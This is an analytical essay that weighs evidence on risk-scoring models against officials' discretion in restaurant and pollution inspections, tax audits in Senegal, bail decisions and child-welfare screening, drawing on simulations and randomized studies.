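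### The claim that violations came to light a week earlier

The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* claims that the model found establishments with critical violations seven and a half days earlier on average. It says the first half of the work uncovered 69 per cent of these establishments, compared with 55 per cent in normal operations. That would have meant finding 37 more in the first month.

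Analysts simulated the new schedule by taking 1,637 inspections that had already happened in September and October 2014 and rearranging their dates on a computer. Some press reports presented this as a change in what inspectors had done. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) says that inspectors visited the high-risk restaurants first over a two-month period. PBS's *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media* says that the rate of finding violations rose by 25 per cent, which matches the change from 55 to 69 per cent in the first half of the simulation. Over the full two months, the number of violations could not change, because the actual and simulated schedules contained the same inspections.

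The analysts moved the restaurants with the highest scores to the earliest dates, without changing the number of inspections on each day or the inspector assigned to each restaurant. They then compared the new date of each critical violation with the real one. Inspectors would have found the violations an average of 7.4 days earlier, but the standard deviation was 25 days, so many restaurants with violations moved to a later date.

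The simulation assumes that an inspector would have found the same violations on any day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues found that citations for unsafe food temperatures were more common in warmer months, even among restaurants in the same chain. The model also uses the temperature on the day of inspection, which changes when the inspection is moved to another day. Temperature has only a small weight in the model, so this probably did not create much of the gain.

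More seriously, inspectors could not have carried out the simulated schedule. It put all 99 restaurants linked to the Purple group among the first 234 inspections, or roughly the first nine days. If Purple inspectors had kept their own restaurants, as the simulation assumed, they would have had to do two months' work in that time and then stop. If the city had given some of those restaurants to Brown inspectors instead, it would probably have recorded far fewer violations. At least part of the seven-day gain was therefore impossible.

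Results after 2015 do not show whether the model worked in practice. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if routine inspections caught violations earlier, inspectors answering complaints should find no more violations than before. But hit rates rose for both kinds of inspection. Health department staff thought changes they had made after feedback from the state might explain the rise. A model that only changes the order of visits could speed up detection without affecting the annual hit rate, so the rise is weak evidence either way.

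Even if the model did help inspectors find violations sooner, that might not prevent much illness. Kannan and colleagues cite a study from the Seattle area in which poor inspection results predicted outbreaks, and one from Miami-Dade County in which they did not.

### Strict inspectors and favoured districts

The inspector groups might have had different hit rates because some worked in areas with worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues checked this by looking at restaurants that inspectors from two or more groups had visited. They concluded that the difference came mainly from the inspectors.

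Singh and colleagues then repeated the city's simulation over 16 periods of 60 days and compared nine regions of Chicago. Under the real schedule, inspectors found critical violations at about the same average time in every region. Under the model's schedule, they found them earlier than average in four regions and later in five, with delays of at least ten days in two. Purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre, and Brown inspectors mostly in the northwest and southwest. The model scheduled whole districts earlier because strict inspectors covered them. The researchers found only small differences between racial and income groups.

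Removing the inspector groups and refitting the model did not solve the problem. A restaurant in a strict inspector's district is more likely to have a critical violation on its record, and the model still uses that record. Singh and colleagues also tried three methods of training the model under fairness constraints. All three reduced the differences between regions, but substantial differences remained.

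Changing how the city used the scores worked better. One approach kept the original model but left the inspector group blank when scoring restaurants. Another kept the full scores but ranked each group's restaurants separately, so that each group started with its own riskiest restaurants. This allocation rule nearly removed the differences between inspector groups and narrowed those between regions. Inspectors would have found violations later than under the city's simulated schedule but sooner than under the real one. The rule also kept each group's daily workload unchanged, so inspectors could have followed it, though it may have required extra travel.

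Boston's pilot had a similar safeguard. It ranked restaurants separately within each ward, where the same few inspectors had usually made the past visits. A strict inspector in one ward therefore could not push restaurants in another ward down the list.

### Which faults an override can correct

Chicago's schedule already allowed case-by-case overrides. The director of food protection combined the model's scores with expert knowledge and practical constraints before assigning inspections. She could move a restaurant up the list because baseball season was about to start, or postpone a visit because the kitchen was closed for repairs.

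Such overrides are a poor way to correct for differences between inspectors, because those differences affect every score in the city. The director would have had to adjust thousands of scores by hand, and she could not have told from a single low score whether the restaurant was clean or its inspector was lenient. Ranking each inspector's restaurants separately corrects the order without changing the model.

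Neither remedy helps if a lenient inspector misses the same hazard on every visit. Selective labels are a smaller problem in Chicago than in Flint or Boston because inspectors visit every establishment, but the labels are unreliable. The scores could match future citations perfectly and still be a poor guide to hygiene. To find out which groups of inspectors are right, the department would need to send inspectors from different groups to the same restaurants at about the same time. It could then retrain its inspectors, and then the model.

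Another fault in the model is that it treats all 14 critical violations alike, so a missing hand-washing facility counts as much as an infected worker handling food. An official can have a restaurant inspected sooner if she knows of a specific danger there, but to prioritise the most dangerous violations across the whole city, analysts would have to change the outcome the model predicts.

In July 2018, Chicago adopted a new food code that changed how it classified violations, while the model still relied on the old categories. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching the old violations to the new ones, because one year of inspections under the new code might not be enough to retrain the model. They described the model as still in use in October 2019, but whether Chicago uses it in 2026 is uncertain.

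## Environmental inspections in the United States and India

Chicago's inspectors eventually reach every restaurant, so a poor ranking there only delays some inspections. Pollution regulators often visit only a small share of their plants each year, and a plant near the bottom of a ranking may go years without an inspection. Its managers may run their treatment equipment only when they expect a visit. Cities searching for lead pipes don't have this problem, because their plans to dig don't change what a pipe is made of.

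Two studies from 2018 seem to conflict on how well officials choose where to inspect. In a simulation for the United States, using a model to choose inspections yielded several times as many violations as existing practice. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the inspections officials chose themselves were much more useful than the random ones researchers added.

### A simulation for the Clean Water Act

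Under the US Clean Water Act, a facility that discharges waste from a pipe into a river, lake or other surface water needs a permit, which limits what it may release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets the states run the permit system in all but a few cases. The EPA and the states together oversee more than 300,000 facilities and can inspect less than 10 per cent of them a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018).

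In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (2018), Hino, Benami and Brooks used data from past inspections to predict how likely each facility was to fail one. The inputs included the facility's location, industry, and history of inspections and violations. They scored every facility, including those that inspectors had never visited, and then simulated reassigning the inspections under four sets of rules.

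With the fewest restrictions, the reassigned inspections would detect over seven times as many violations as existing practice. When Hino and colleagues guaranteed every facility a minimum chance of inspection and accounted for each state's inspection budget, the estimate fell to twice as many. Stanford News describes the least restricted version as unlikely in the real world, so the doubling is the more realistic estimate.

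A sevenfold gain from the same number of inspections is possible only if at most one in seven existing inspections finds a violation, because no hit rate can exceed 100 per cent. Flint's replacement crews had a hit rate of 81 per cent in 2016 and 2017, so they could not have raised it by even a quarter.

### The price of giving every state its share

Most states run their own permit programmes with their own inspectors, so inspectors cannot be moved from Vermont to Texas to follow a national ranking. State budgets therefore limit the ranking in much the same way as the rule that put work in every ward of Flint in 2018, but this limit applies even if no politician insists on equal treatment.

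The state budgets and the minimum chance of inspection together cause the fall from seven times to double. A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to separate their effects. Two states, East and West, each have 1,000 facilities and money for 60 inspections. A well-calibrated model scores 20 facilities in East and 100 in West at 0.6, and all the others at 0.05.

| How the states choose 120 inspections | Expected violations found | Multiple of random choice |
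|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 1 |
| One ranking for both states | 72 | 7.2 |
| Separate rankings, 60 inspections each | 50 | 5.0 |
| One ranking for 60 inspections, the other 60 at random | 40 | 4.0 |
| Separate rankings for 30 inspections each, another 30 each at random | 35 | 3.5 |

Splitting the inspections equally between the states reduces the number of finds by 22 if the states otherwise follow the ranking strictly. The reduction is only five if they already choose half their inspections at random, because fewer ranked inspections are then left for the state limits to affect. The effect of a regional rule therefore depends on the other rules in place, and it can be quite small when they already require some inspections to depart from the ranking.

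The minimum chance of inspection also uses more of an agency's capacity than it appears to. An agency that can visit 10 per cent of its facilities a year might promise each of them at least a 5 per cent chance, which would take up nearly half of all visits. The smaller the agency's capacity, the larger the share that the same promise uses.

### Where the simulated gain could go wrong

Hino and colleagues used the risk scores both to choose facilities and to predict how many violations inspectors would find there. This tends to overstate the benefit of using a model. Suppose 1,000 facilities each have a 10 per cent risk of a violation, but random errors lead the model to score half of them at 5 per cent and half at 15 per cent. An agency that inspected 100 facilities from the higher group would expect 15 violations but find about ten. The simulation would show a 50 per cent gain over random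 selection, even though the ranking contained no information.

The Clean Water Act model surely had some predictive value, since past violations and industry type plausibly help predict future violations. But selective labels make its scores least reliable for the kinds of facilities that inspectors rarely visited. The size of the gain depends heavily on those facilities, because a simulation can improve on existing practice only by sending inspectors to different places.

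A simulation also doesn't account for facilities changing their behaviour in response to the algorithm. Hino told Stanford News that algorithms "can perpetuate bias at times and they can be gamed". A hog farm might alter the data it reports to look safer, or a facility that knows the algorithm is unlikely to select it might take less care.

The second risk arises because a low chance of inspection weakens deterrence. Suppose a factory spends $10,000 a year running its treatment equipment and faces a $200,000 penalty if an inspector finds it switched off. An owner who cares only about money will run the equipment if the annual chance of inspection is above 5 per cent. Under a strict ranking, a factory near the bottom has almost no chance of inspection, so its owner switches the equipment off. The ranking has then caused a violation at a site it rated as safe, and inspectors will not find it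 because they no longer visit.

Keeping the scores secret would only partly help, because an owner who has not seen an inspector in six years can make a good guess at the factory's rank.

Hino and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some facilities at random, whatever their scores, and retraining the model periodically. Retraining relies on the random inspections because it cannot reveal that a supposedly safe factory has become careless unless somebody has visited factories like it. Unlike Flint's exploratory inspections, random visits to factories also give owners a reason to keep complying.

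Regulators still have to decide how many visits to use this way. *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*, a 2013 conference paper, explored the trade-off by dividing inspections into a statistical sample, mainly for collecting data, and a risk-based sample aimed at high-risk facilities. It also used the statistical sample to predict how long each inspection would take, which is sensible because an inspector may be able to check several small workshops in the time one refinery takes.

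### Who ends up on the list

One way to avoid the selective-labels problem is to train a model on facilities' own reports, because permit holders must normally file these every month whether or not an inspector visits. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, did this with EPA's database of more than 270 million records. However, this method relies on facilities to supply evidence against themselves, which they can withhold by not filing.

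Many facilities did not file their reports. About 37,800 held general permits, which cover many similar dischargers at once. In the 2018 fiscal year, 10,110 of them were in "significant noncompliance", EPA's most serious category, because they had failed to submit reports, and only 953 were in it because of their discharges. Benami and colleagues point out that the number of discharge violators would probably be much higher if everyone had reported. Failing to report is an offence, but it may have milder consequences than admitting to a serious discharge.

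EPA set out to halve the rate of significant noncompliance between 2019 and 2022. The initiative at first covered only the roughly 28,300 facilities with individual permits, because states did not yet have to send EPA the reports of facilities with general permits. This left out about 42 per cent of the country's sewage treatment plants, although their discharge limits were broadly similar to those of plants with individual permits. Which type of permit a plant has depends largely on its state's past practice, and neighbouring states such as Virginia and North Carolina classified the same kind of plant differently.

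This had the effect of an allocation rule, though nobody had chosen it as one, because it excluded facilities before any model could rank them. The exclusions were not neutral, since the areas around facilities with general permits had an average minority population of 24 per cent, against about 19 per cent for those with individual permits. An official who checks only whether inspectors are following the ranking would not notice the exclusions, because the missing plants are not on it.

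The choice of what to predict also changed the list. A facility counted as a serious violator if it exceeded a limit twice within two quarters by a set margin (40 per cent for ordinary pollutants, 20 per cent for toxic ones), or four times by any amount. Past that threshold, the size of the excess made no difference. Among individually permitted facilities that broke the rules on nitrogen, one accounted for 40 per cent of the total excess, measured as a percentage of each facility's limit, while the less serious half together accounted for 1.8 per cent.

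Benami and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a facility would be in violation and another to predict how far it would exceed its limits. Each picked 1,392 facilities for the last quarter of 2019:

| What the model predicted | Share in violation | Average excess over limits | Average minority share nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a violation would occur | 97% | 116% | 16.7% |
| Size of the excess | 87% | 210% | 19% |

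Both models used the same inputs and statistical method, yet their selections overlapped by only about half. The model that predicted violations had the higher hit rate, but the one that predicted the excess found much more pollution. The analysts' choice of what to predict therefore changed about half of the selected facilities, and few officials would change that many by overriding a ranking case by case.

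The 97 per cent does not show how well inspectors would do on surprise visits, because a facility's status depended on its discharges over two quarters and the model already had the reports for one of them. The other model was much less precise. Its typical error was only about a sixth smaller than if it had predicted the average excess for every facility, mainly because it failed to predict the few extreme cases that a regulator would most want to find.

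### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat experiment tested officials' choices about which plants to inspect by adding inspections at plants they could not choose. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They selected 960 highly polluting plants in the districts of Ahmedabad, Surat and Valsad and randomly assigned half to receive extra inspections.

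The experiment began in August 2009. In the year before, the plants averaged about 1.2 inspections each, and roughly 40 per cent received fewer than the rules prescribed. The experiment paid for enough visits to bring the treated plants up to the minimum. Each was certain to get one visit in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in such experiments. That averages about three visits a year. The board continued to choose its other inspections as before.

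The board's own teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, carried out the visits. The officials who decided whether to act on an inspection report did not know whether the plant was in the treatment or the comparison group. Otherwise, they might have ignored reports they had not asked for. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) finds no sign that the officials treated the two groups differently once they had the same facts.

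The extra visits found many violations, but mostly moderate ones. Inspectors recorded many more plants above the legal limit, and above twice the limit, in the treatment group than in the comparison group. They found no more plants at five or ten times the limit, according to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, which the researchers wrote for general readers in Microeconomic Insights. The board had already been visiting the worst polluters.

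The extra random inspections found many readings above the limit, but almost no additional readings bad enough for the board to punish. A simple hit rate that counted every reading above the limit would therefore have overstated the value of these inspections.

The extra inspections had a small effect on pollution. In a survey at the end of the experiment, about 61 per cent of readings at comparison plants were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised the share within the limit by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost eight points. They had no detectable effect on the share of readings above two, five or ten times the limit. The managers who responded seem to have been those whose plants needed only a small improvement to get under the limit.

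### Why more visits changed so little

Most plants already had pollution-control equipment, and it worked when managers ran it. The board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. But it used those powers almost entirely against extreme polluters, so an average plant had little to fear from even frequent inspections.

According to estimates in the supplement, the board took no further action about 70 per cent of the time even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the limit. For plants with no recent reading, the figure was about 86 per cent.

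This weakens the deterrence argument for random inspections, at least in places like Gujarat. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of inspection was enough because a $200,000 penalty followed. If only one detected violation in 20 led to that penalty, even annual inspections would not deter the owner, since the expected penalty would be no more than the $10,000 saved by leaving the equipment off. Hino and colleagues' minimum chance of inspection would still provide data in such a system, but it would deter few violations unless regulators also punished ordinary violators.

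### What the officials' discretion was worth

The experiment showed that random extra inspections achieved little. No group of plants received the same number of extra inspections chosen by officials, so Duflo and colleagues used an economic model of how the board and the plants respond to each other to estimate what those would have achieved.

In the model, the board has only a rough idea of which plants are dirty, because it sees only part of what determines their pollution. It divides a fixed number of inspections among the plants to reduce pollution as much as possible. Each plant's managers decide whether to run the pollution-control equipment by comparing the cost of running it with the penalties they expect. Duflo and colleagues estimated the penalties from the board's records of its dealings with plants. They used the randomly added inspections to measure how plants respond, because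 the board chooses to visit dirty plants more often, and a simple comparison would make inspections appear to cause pollution.

The estimates imply that the board concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. The inspections the board chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

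That threefold advantage depends on the model's assumptions, including that the board was trying to reduce pollution. Officials with discretion might also visit plants that pay bribes or avoid those with powerful owners. The experiment gives some independent support for the assumption about the board's aim, since random visits found fewer extreme violators than the board's own visits did. If favours had mainly determined where inspectors went, the random visits should have found many extreme polluters.

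Officials who visit the same factory ten times a year may have little information about where else to inspect. In simulations with 900 invented plants, the supplement compares regulators with better and worse information. The badly informed regulator did best by repeatedly visiting the few plants with the most alarming signals. The better-informed regulator spread its visits more widely because it could be confident that moderately dirty plants would also respond.

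### Evidence that officials knew more than their records

The most useful evidence in the supplement is about officials' private knowledge. Surveyors measured pollution at the plants at the end of the experiment but did not give the board the readings. Duflo and colleagues then counted how often the board inspected each comparison plant over the following year, when the board itself chose which plants to inspect.

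Plants received 1.4 inspections on average, and those that the surveyors had found at more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more than plants within the limit. The board had never seen the surveyors' readings. The relationship between those readings and later inspections was just as strong after the researchers accounted for each plant's size, industry and fuel, the board's recent actions against it and the board's own latest readings. The officials were evidently responding to other information, perhaps complaints, visible smoke or what inspectors had heard locally.

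The evidence is suggestive. It covers only 388 plants, and the estimates for individual levels of pollution are imprecise, though together they are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also reduced the board's records to broad categories, and a model that used every past reading and letter might have captured some of what looks like private knowledge. Still, this is one of the few studies of inspections that can separate what officials know from what their files contain, because the surveyors kept their readings from the board.

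The officials still knew little, because they often had to judge a year of emissions from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. Microeconomic Insights suggests stronger audits or sensors that send readings to the regulator continuously. Better measurement would help officials choose which plants to inspect. It would help a predictive model at least as much, because a model trained on two half-hour checks a year would learn mainly from noise.

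Kang and Silveira found a similar benefit from discretion over water-pollution penalties in California. They estimated that regulators punished similar violations differently mostly because some dischargers faced higher compliance costs, and much less because of the regulators' own preferences. Removing this discretion would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among the dischargers whose violations do the most harm. Like the threefold figure from Gujarat, this result comes from an economic model. It also concerns how regulators respond to violations they have found, not how they choose where to inspect.

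### Why the American and Indian results fit together

Officials can choose much better than chance and still do worse than a good model. Suppose that 100 inspections would find 10 serious violations if chosen at random, 30 if chosen by officials and 60 if chosen by a trained model. A study like Gujarat's would support officials' discretion because it would compare their 30 with the random 10, while one like the Clean Water Act simulation would support replacing that discretion with a model because it would compare the model's 60 with the officials' 30.

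The real figures cannot be compared on one scale like this, because Hino and colleagues counted failed inspections, while Duflo and colleagues estimated reductions in pollution, in another country with different penalties. Existing practice in the United States also probably includes routine visits, so the simulated gain does not measure officials' judgement alone. Neither study shows what a trained model would have achieved in Gujarat. It might have done better than the board by using the board's records more consistently, or worse because it lacked whatever the inspectors had heard.

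The Gujarat result is evidence against replacing officials' discretion with equal or random visits, such as a rule guaranteeing every plant the same number of inspections, but not against ranking plants for inspection. The American simulation suggests that regulators miss many violations, but it cannot show that inspectors should never depart from the model's list, because inspectors had no chance to use what they knew.

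Results from field trials that could settle the question for environmental inspections are hard to find, even in 2026. University of Chicago (2019) slides describe a model that estimates the chance that an inspection of a hazardous-waste site will find a severe violation. The analysts trained it on earlier records and compared its predictions with violations in 2014. This is a useful check on past data, but no inspector used the predictions. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says environmental regulators have been slow to adopt such methods. It recommends combining them with local information about which violations matter most.

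Gujarat's design would need only one more group of plants to provide the missing comparison between officials' choices and a model's. A regulator could randomly divide its plants into three groups and give each group the same number of extra inspections. Officials would choose which plants to inspect in the first group, a model would choose in the second, and a lottery would decide in the third. Independent surveyors would then measure pollution at all the plants, including uninspected ones, and withhold the readings from the regulator. An experiment with tax audits in Senegal has already compared officials' choices with an algorithm's.

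## Tax audits, bail decisions and child-welfare screening

Tax inspectors in much of sub-Saharan Africa have wide discretion over which firms to audit. They can use informal knowledge that isn't in any database, but their choices may also reflect misjudgement, bias or corruption, as Bachas (2018) noted in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) registered an experiment, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, to test whether Senegal's inspectors or an algorithm would choose better.

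### Tax audits in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors selected half of Senegal's annual audit programme and an algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm was a transparent risk-scoring rule, simpler than a trained model. The study's data included tax returns, customs records and government payments to firms (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). Such records can reveal that a firm declared less in sales than the government alone paid it.

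Audits chosen by the algorithm detected 47 per cent less evasion than those chosen by the inspectors and were less cost-effective. Using the algorithm did not reduce corruption. The tax administration was also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected it.

Inspectors who leave a selected audit undone are overriding the selection in that case. Nobody knows what the missing audits would have found, and they could account for much of the gap. For illustration, inspectors might have carried out 70 per cent of their own selections and 53 per cent of the algorithm's. If the 47 per cent gap covers every selected case, audited or not, the missing audits alone would explain a shortfall of 24 per cent, and the algorithm's completed audits would have found about 30 per cent less on average than the inspectors' own. Brockmeyer says in an abstract for a talk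 that recorded differences between the firms cannot explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits took place. Inspectors may have known that a firm had nothing to hide, or they may have preferred their own cases.

The estimated gap varies widely between versions of the study. In 2021, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues reported in *How to target enforcement at scale?* that both methods uncovered equal rates of evasion, but that inspectors picked larger firms and so produced higher fines. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, both detected similar amounts, and the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff time. In another 2025 version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas and colleagues put the algorithm's shortfall at 89 per cent, which means that inspectors' selections yielded about nine times as much as the algorithm's. At 47 per cent, they yielded not quite twice as much.

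For the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code for *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This makes a computing error unlikely, but it doesn't show which way of measuring evasion is best, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

Bachas and colleagues think that inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data could explain the results. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Boston's restaurant inspectors did worse than a simple average of past violations, but Boston had years of inspection results for the same restaurants.

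Officials in Senegal did not do well at every task. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) studied officials who valued buildings for property tax. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to valuation methods that gave officials more or less discretion, then compared the registered values with market values from licensed assessors (Knebelmann and Sarr, 2023, *Discretion vs. Algorithms*). This design largely avoids selective labels, because an assessor can value any building, whichever method officials used.

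The algorithm looks like the better tool in that study. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. They also found that taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision. Flint's officials had assumed that residents would not accept a computer's prediction about their pipes. They may have been right, since owners can check a tax valuation against neighbouring houses but cannot see a buried pipe.

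### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until the trial. Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. Because the judges have this single aim, their decisions are easier to evaluate than those in a pipe programme, where officials also have to consider infants, travel time and fairness between wards.

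Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool calculated them by adding points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. It then recommended release, usually with regular check-ins, or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations overall, including 54 per cent of those to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

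The researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Selective labels make the second number hard to get, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained. The researchers estimated it in five steps:

1. Judges work shifts on a rota, so defendants arrested at about the same time get a judge almost at random. Over many cases, each judge therefore sees much the same mix of people.
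2. Take the 80 per cent of defendants with the lowest risk scores. An algorithm with an 80 per cent release rate would free all of them, so the missing number is the share of this whole group who would commit misconduct.
3. A judge who released everyone in the group would reveal that share directly. No such judge exists, but some come close.
4. Plot each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among the people she released, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. If judges who release 80 per cent of the group see 12 per cent misconduct, and those who release 90 per cent see 12.5, the line reaches 13 per cent.
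5. Repeat this for other cut-off scores. The results give the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and each judge can then be compared with the algorithm at her own.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and 10 per cent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the final version of the paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16 per cent of released defendants. The researchers estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

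An estimated 69 per cent of judges also did worse than a random draw would have, which implies that they detained people who were less risky than those they released. This result is startling, but it is one of the study's least certain. Of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, about 13.2 of whom committed misconduct. The straight-line estimate is 14.7 cases if judges had released all 100, so the 17 who stayed in jail would have added only 1.5, a rate of about 9 per cent. But the margin of error on the 14.7 is about two points either way, so the rate among detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent. With its own margin of error, the 69 per cent estimate could be anywhere from about 41 to 97 per cent.

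The comparison with the algorithm is firmer, although it also depends on the straight line. Without any assumption about how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. A curved line gives the algorithm a slightly lower misconduct rate than the straight one, so the result is probably not due to the choice of a straight line.

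Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would produce a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges achieved. Total misconduct would still rise, from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free. A city would have to weigh those extra cases against the harm of jailing 17 of every 100 defendants.

Money bail makes overrides harder to interpret. Judges required it in about 47 per cent of cases, though the tool never recommended it, and the researchers counted defendants who could not pay as detained. Some apparent disagreements with the tool therefore depended on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's prediction. The main results held when the researchers classified releases differently.

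### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to have made more effective use of information outside the file, such as a defence lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the city. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts. A judge who outperforms her imitation must be using helpful information that isn't in the records. The better judges outperformed their imitations by a meaningful margin. The others did worse than theirs, which suggests that what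 they picked up in the courtroom mostly added noise.

The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low scores. The researchers found no sign that these later defendants were more dangerous than earlier ones. The better judges largely ignored such cases when making later decisions.

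The weaker judges' overrides widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so concern for racial fairness does not explain these judges' results. The better judges' overrides generally narrowed the gap.

An agency that wants to let only its best people override the model needs a lot of data to identify them. The researchers had about 610 cases per judge, including roughly 110 overrides, and the cases were assigned to judges almost at random. If an inspector overrides the ranking twenty times a year and has always covered the same district, her agency may not be able to tell before she retires whether she does it well.

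### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. A worker decides whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending an investigator to the family. The family may never learn that anyone called if she screens the report out.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child-welfare call workers a risk score for each report. Two models used past records to predict whether the county would later place a child outside the home and whether someone would report the family again. The worker saw the highest result for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the placement score reached 18, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

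For a time, some of the scores were wrong because a fault made the database return zeros for facts such as past contact with the child-welfare system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the errors were small. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

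Workers departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. They screened in 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators' findings supported these choices, as the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that workers screened in, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

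The workers probably did not know that the software was faulty. They could see the caller's account and the county's original records, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. A worker who reads that a family has had three earlier investigations will be worried whatever the score. This is good evidence that people can correct a score when they can see the missing facts, but not that they could notice a subtler fault, such as a model that gives too much weight to an old arrest.

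The study is also better evidence about agreement with the corrected score than about children's safety. The researchers had no outcomes comparable to an investigator's findings for the children whose reports workers screened out, and they could not vary the errors at random. The workers also did not ignore the false labels. They screened in 57 per cent of the mislabelled reports, compared with 45 per cent of all reports, though many of the mislabelled reports would have had fairly high scores anyway.

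The workers did use the tool. Before August 2016, they screened in 58 per cent of reports that met the mandatory threshold on the corrected score; afterwards, they screened in 71 per cent. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) also found that, among the children whom workers screened in, a larger share turned out to need help. But if workers had become better at recognizing safe homes, one would expect fewer new reports about the children they had screened out, and overall such reports did not become less common.

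### A randomized trial in Colorado

Hospital records avoid part of this problem, because a hospital treats an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) used these records to measure the results of a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for some families but not others. The trial covered 4,681 children, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

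The score, again from 1 to 20, summarized the family's past contact with child protection and predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. It could not take the current allegation into account. Workers knew this, and their training included cases in which the score should not decide the matter. State law required an investigation if a caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, even if the family had no history and a score of 1.

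Children whose scores the teams could see had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children, down from 166 (95 per cent confidence interval: 71 fewer to 3 more). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant. The researchers chose the six kinds in advance, but not the method of combining them. None of the six was significant on its own at the 5 per cent level, although all moved in the right direction.

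The teams achieved this without following the ranking. Whether or not they could see the score, they investigated about 30 per cent of reports and were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones. They had good reasons for departing from the ranking. They often decided based on the current allegation, and many high-scoring families had also had an investigation recently, so another visit might have added little.

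Access to the score changed which children the teams picked at any given score. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The teams also referred somewhat more often in their notes to siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

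The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. It did not test the algorithm alone, because letting it decide was legally and practically infeasible. The researchers instead used two indirect methods to estimate what would have happened if workers had strictly followed the score. They concluded that workers using the score with their own judgment would probably have done better than the algorithm alone. This is plausible because the algorithm could not consider the allegation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the randomized comparison.

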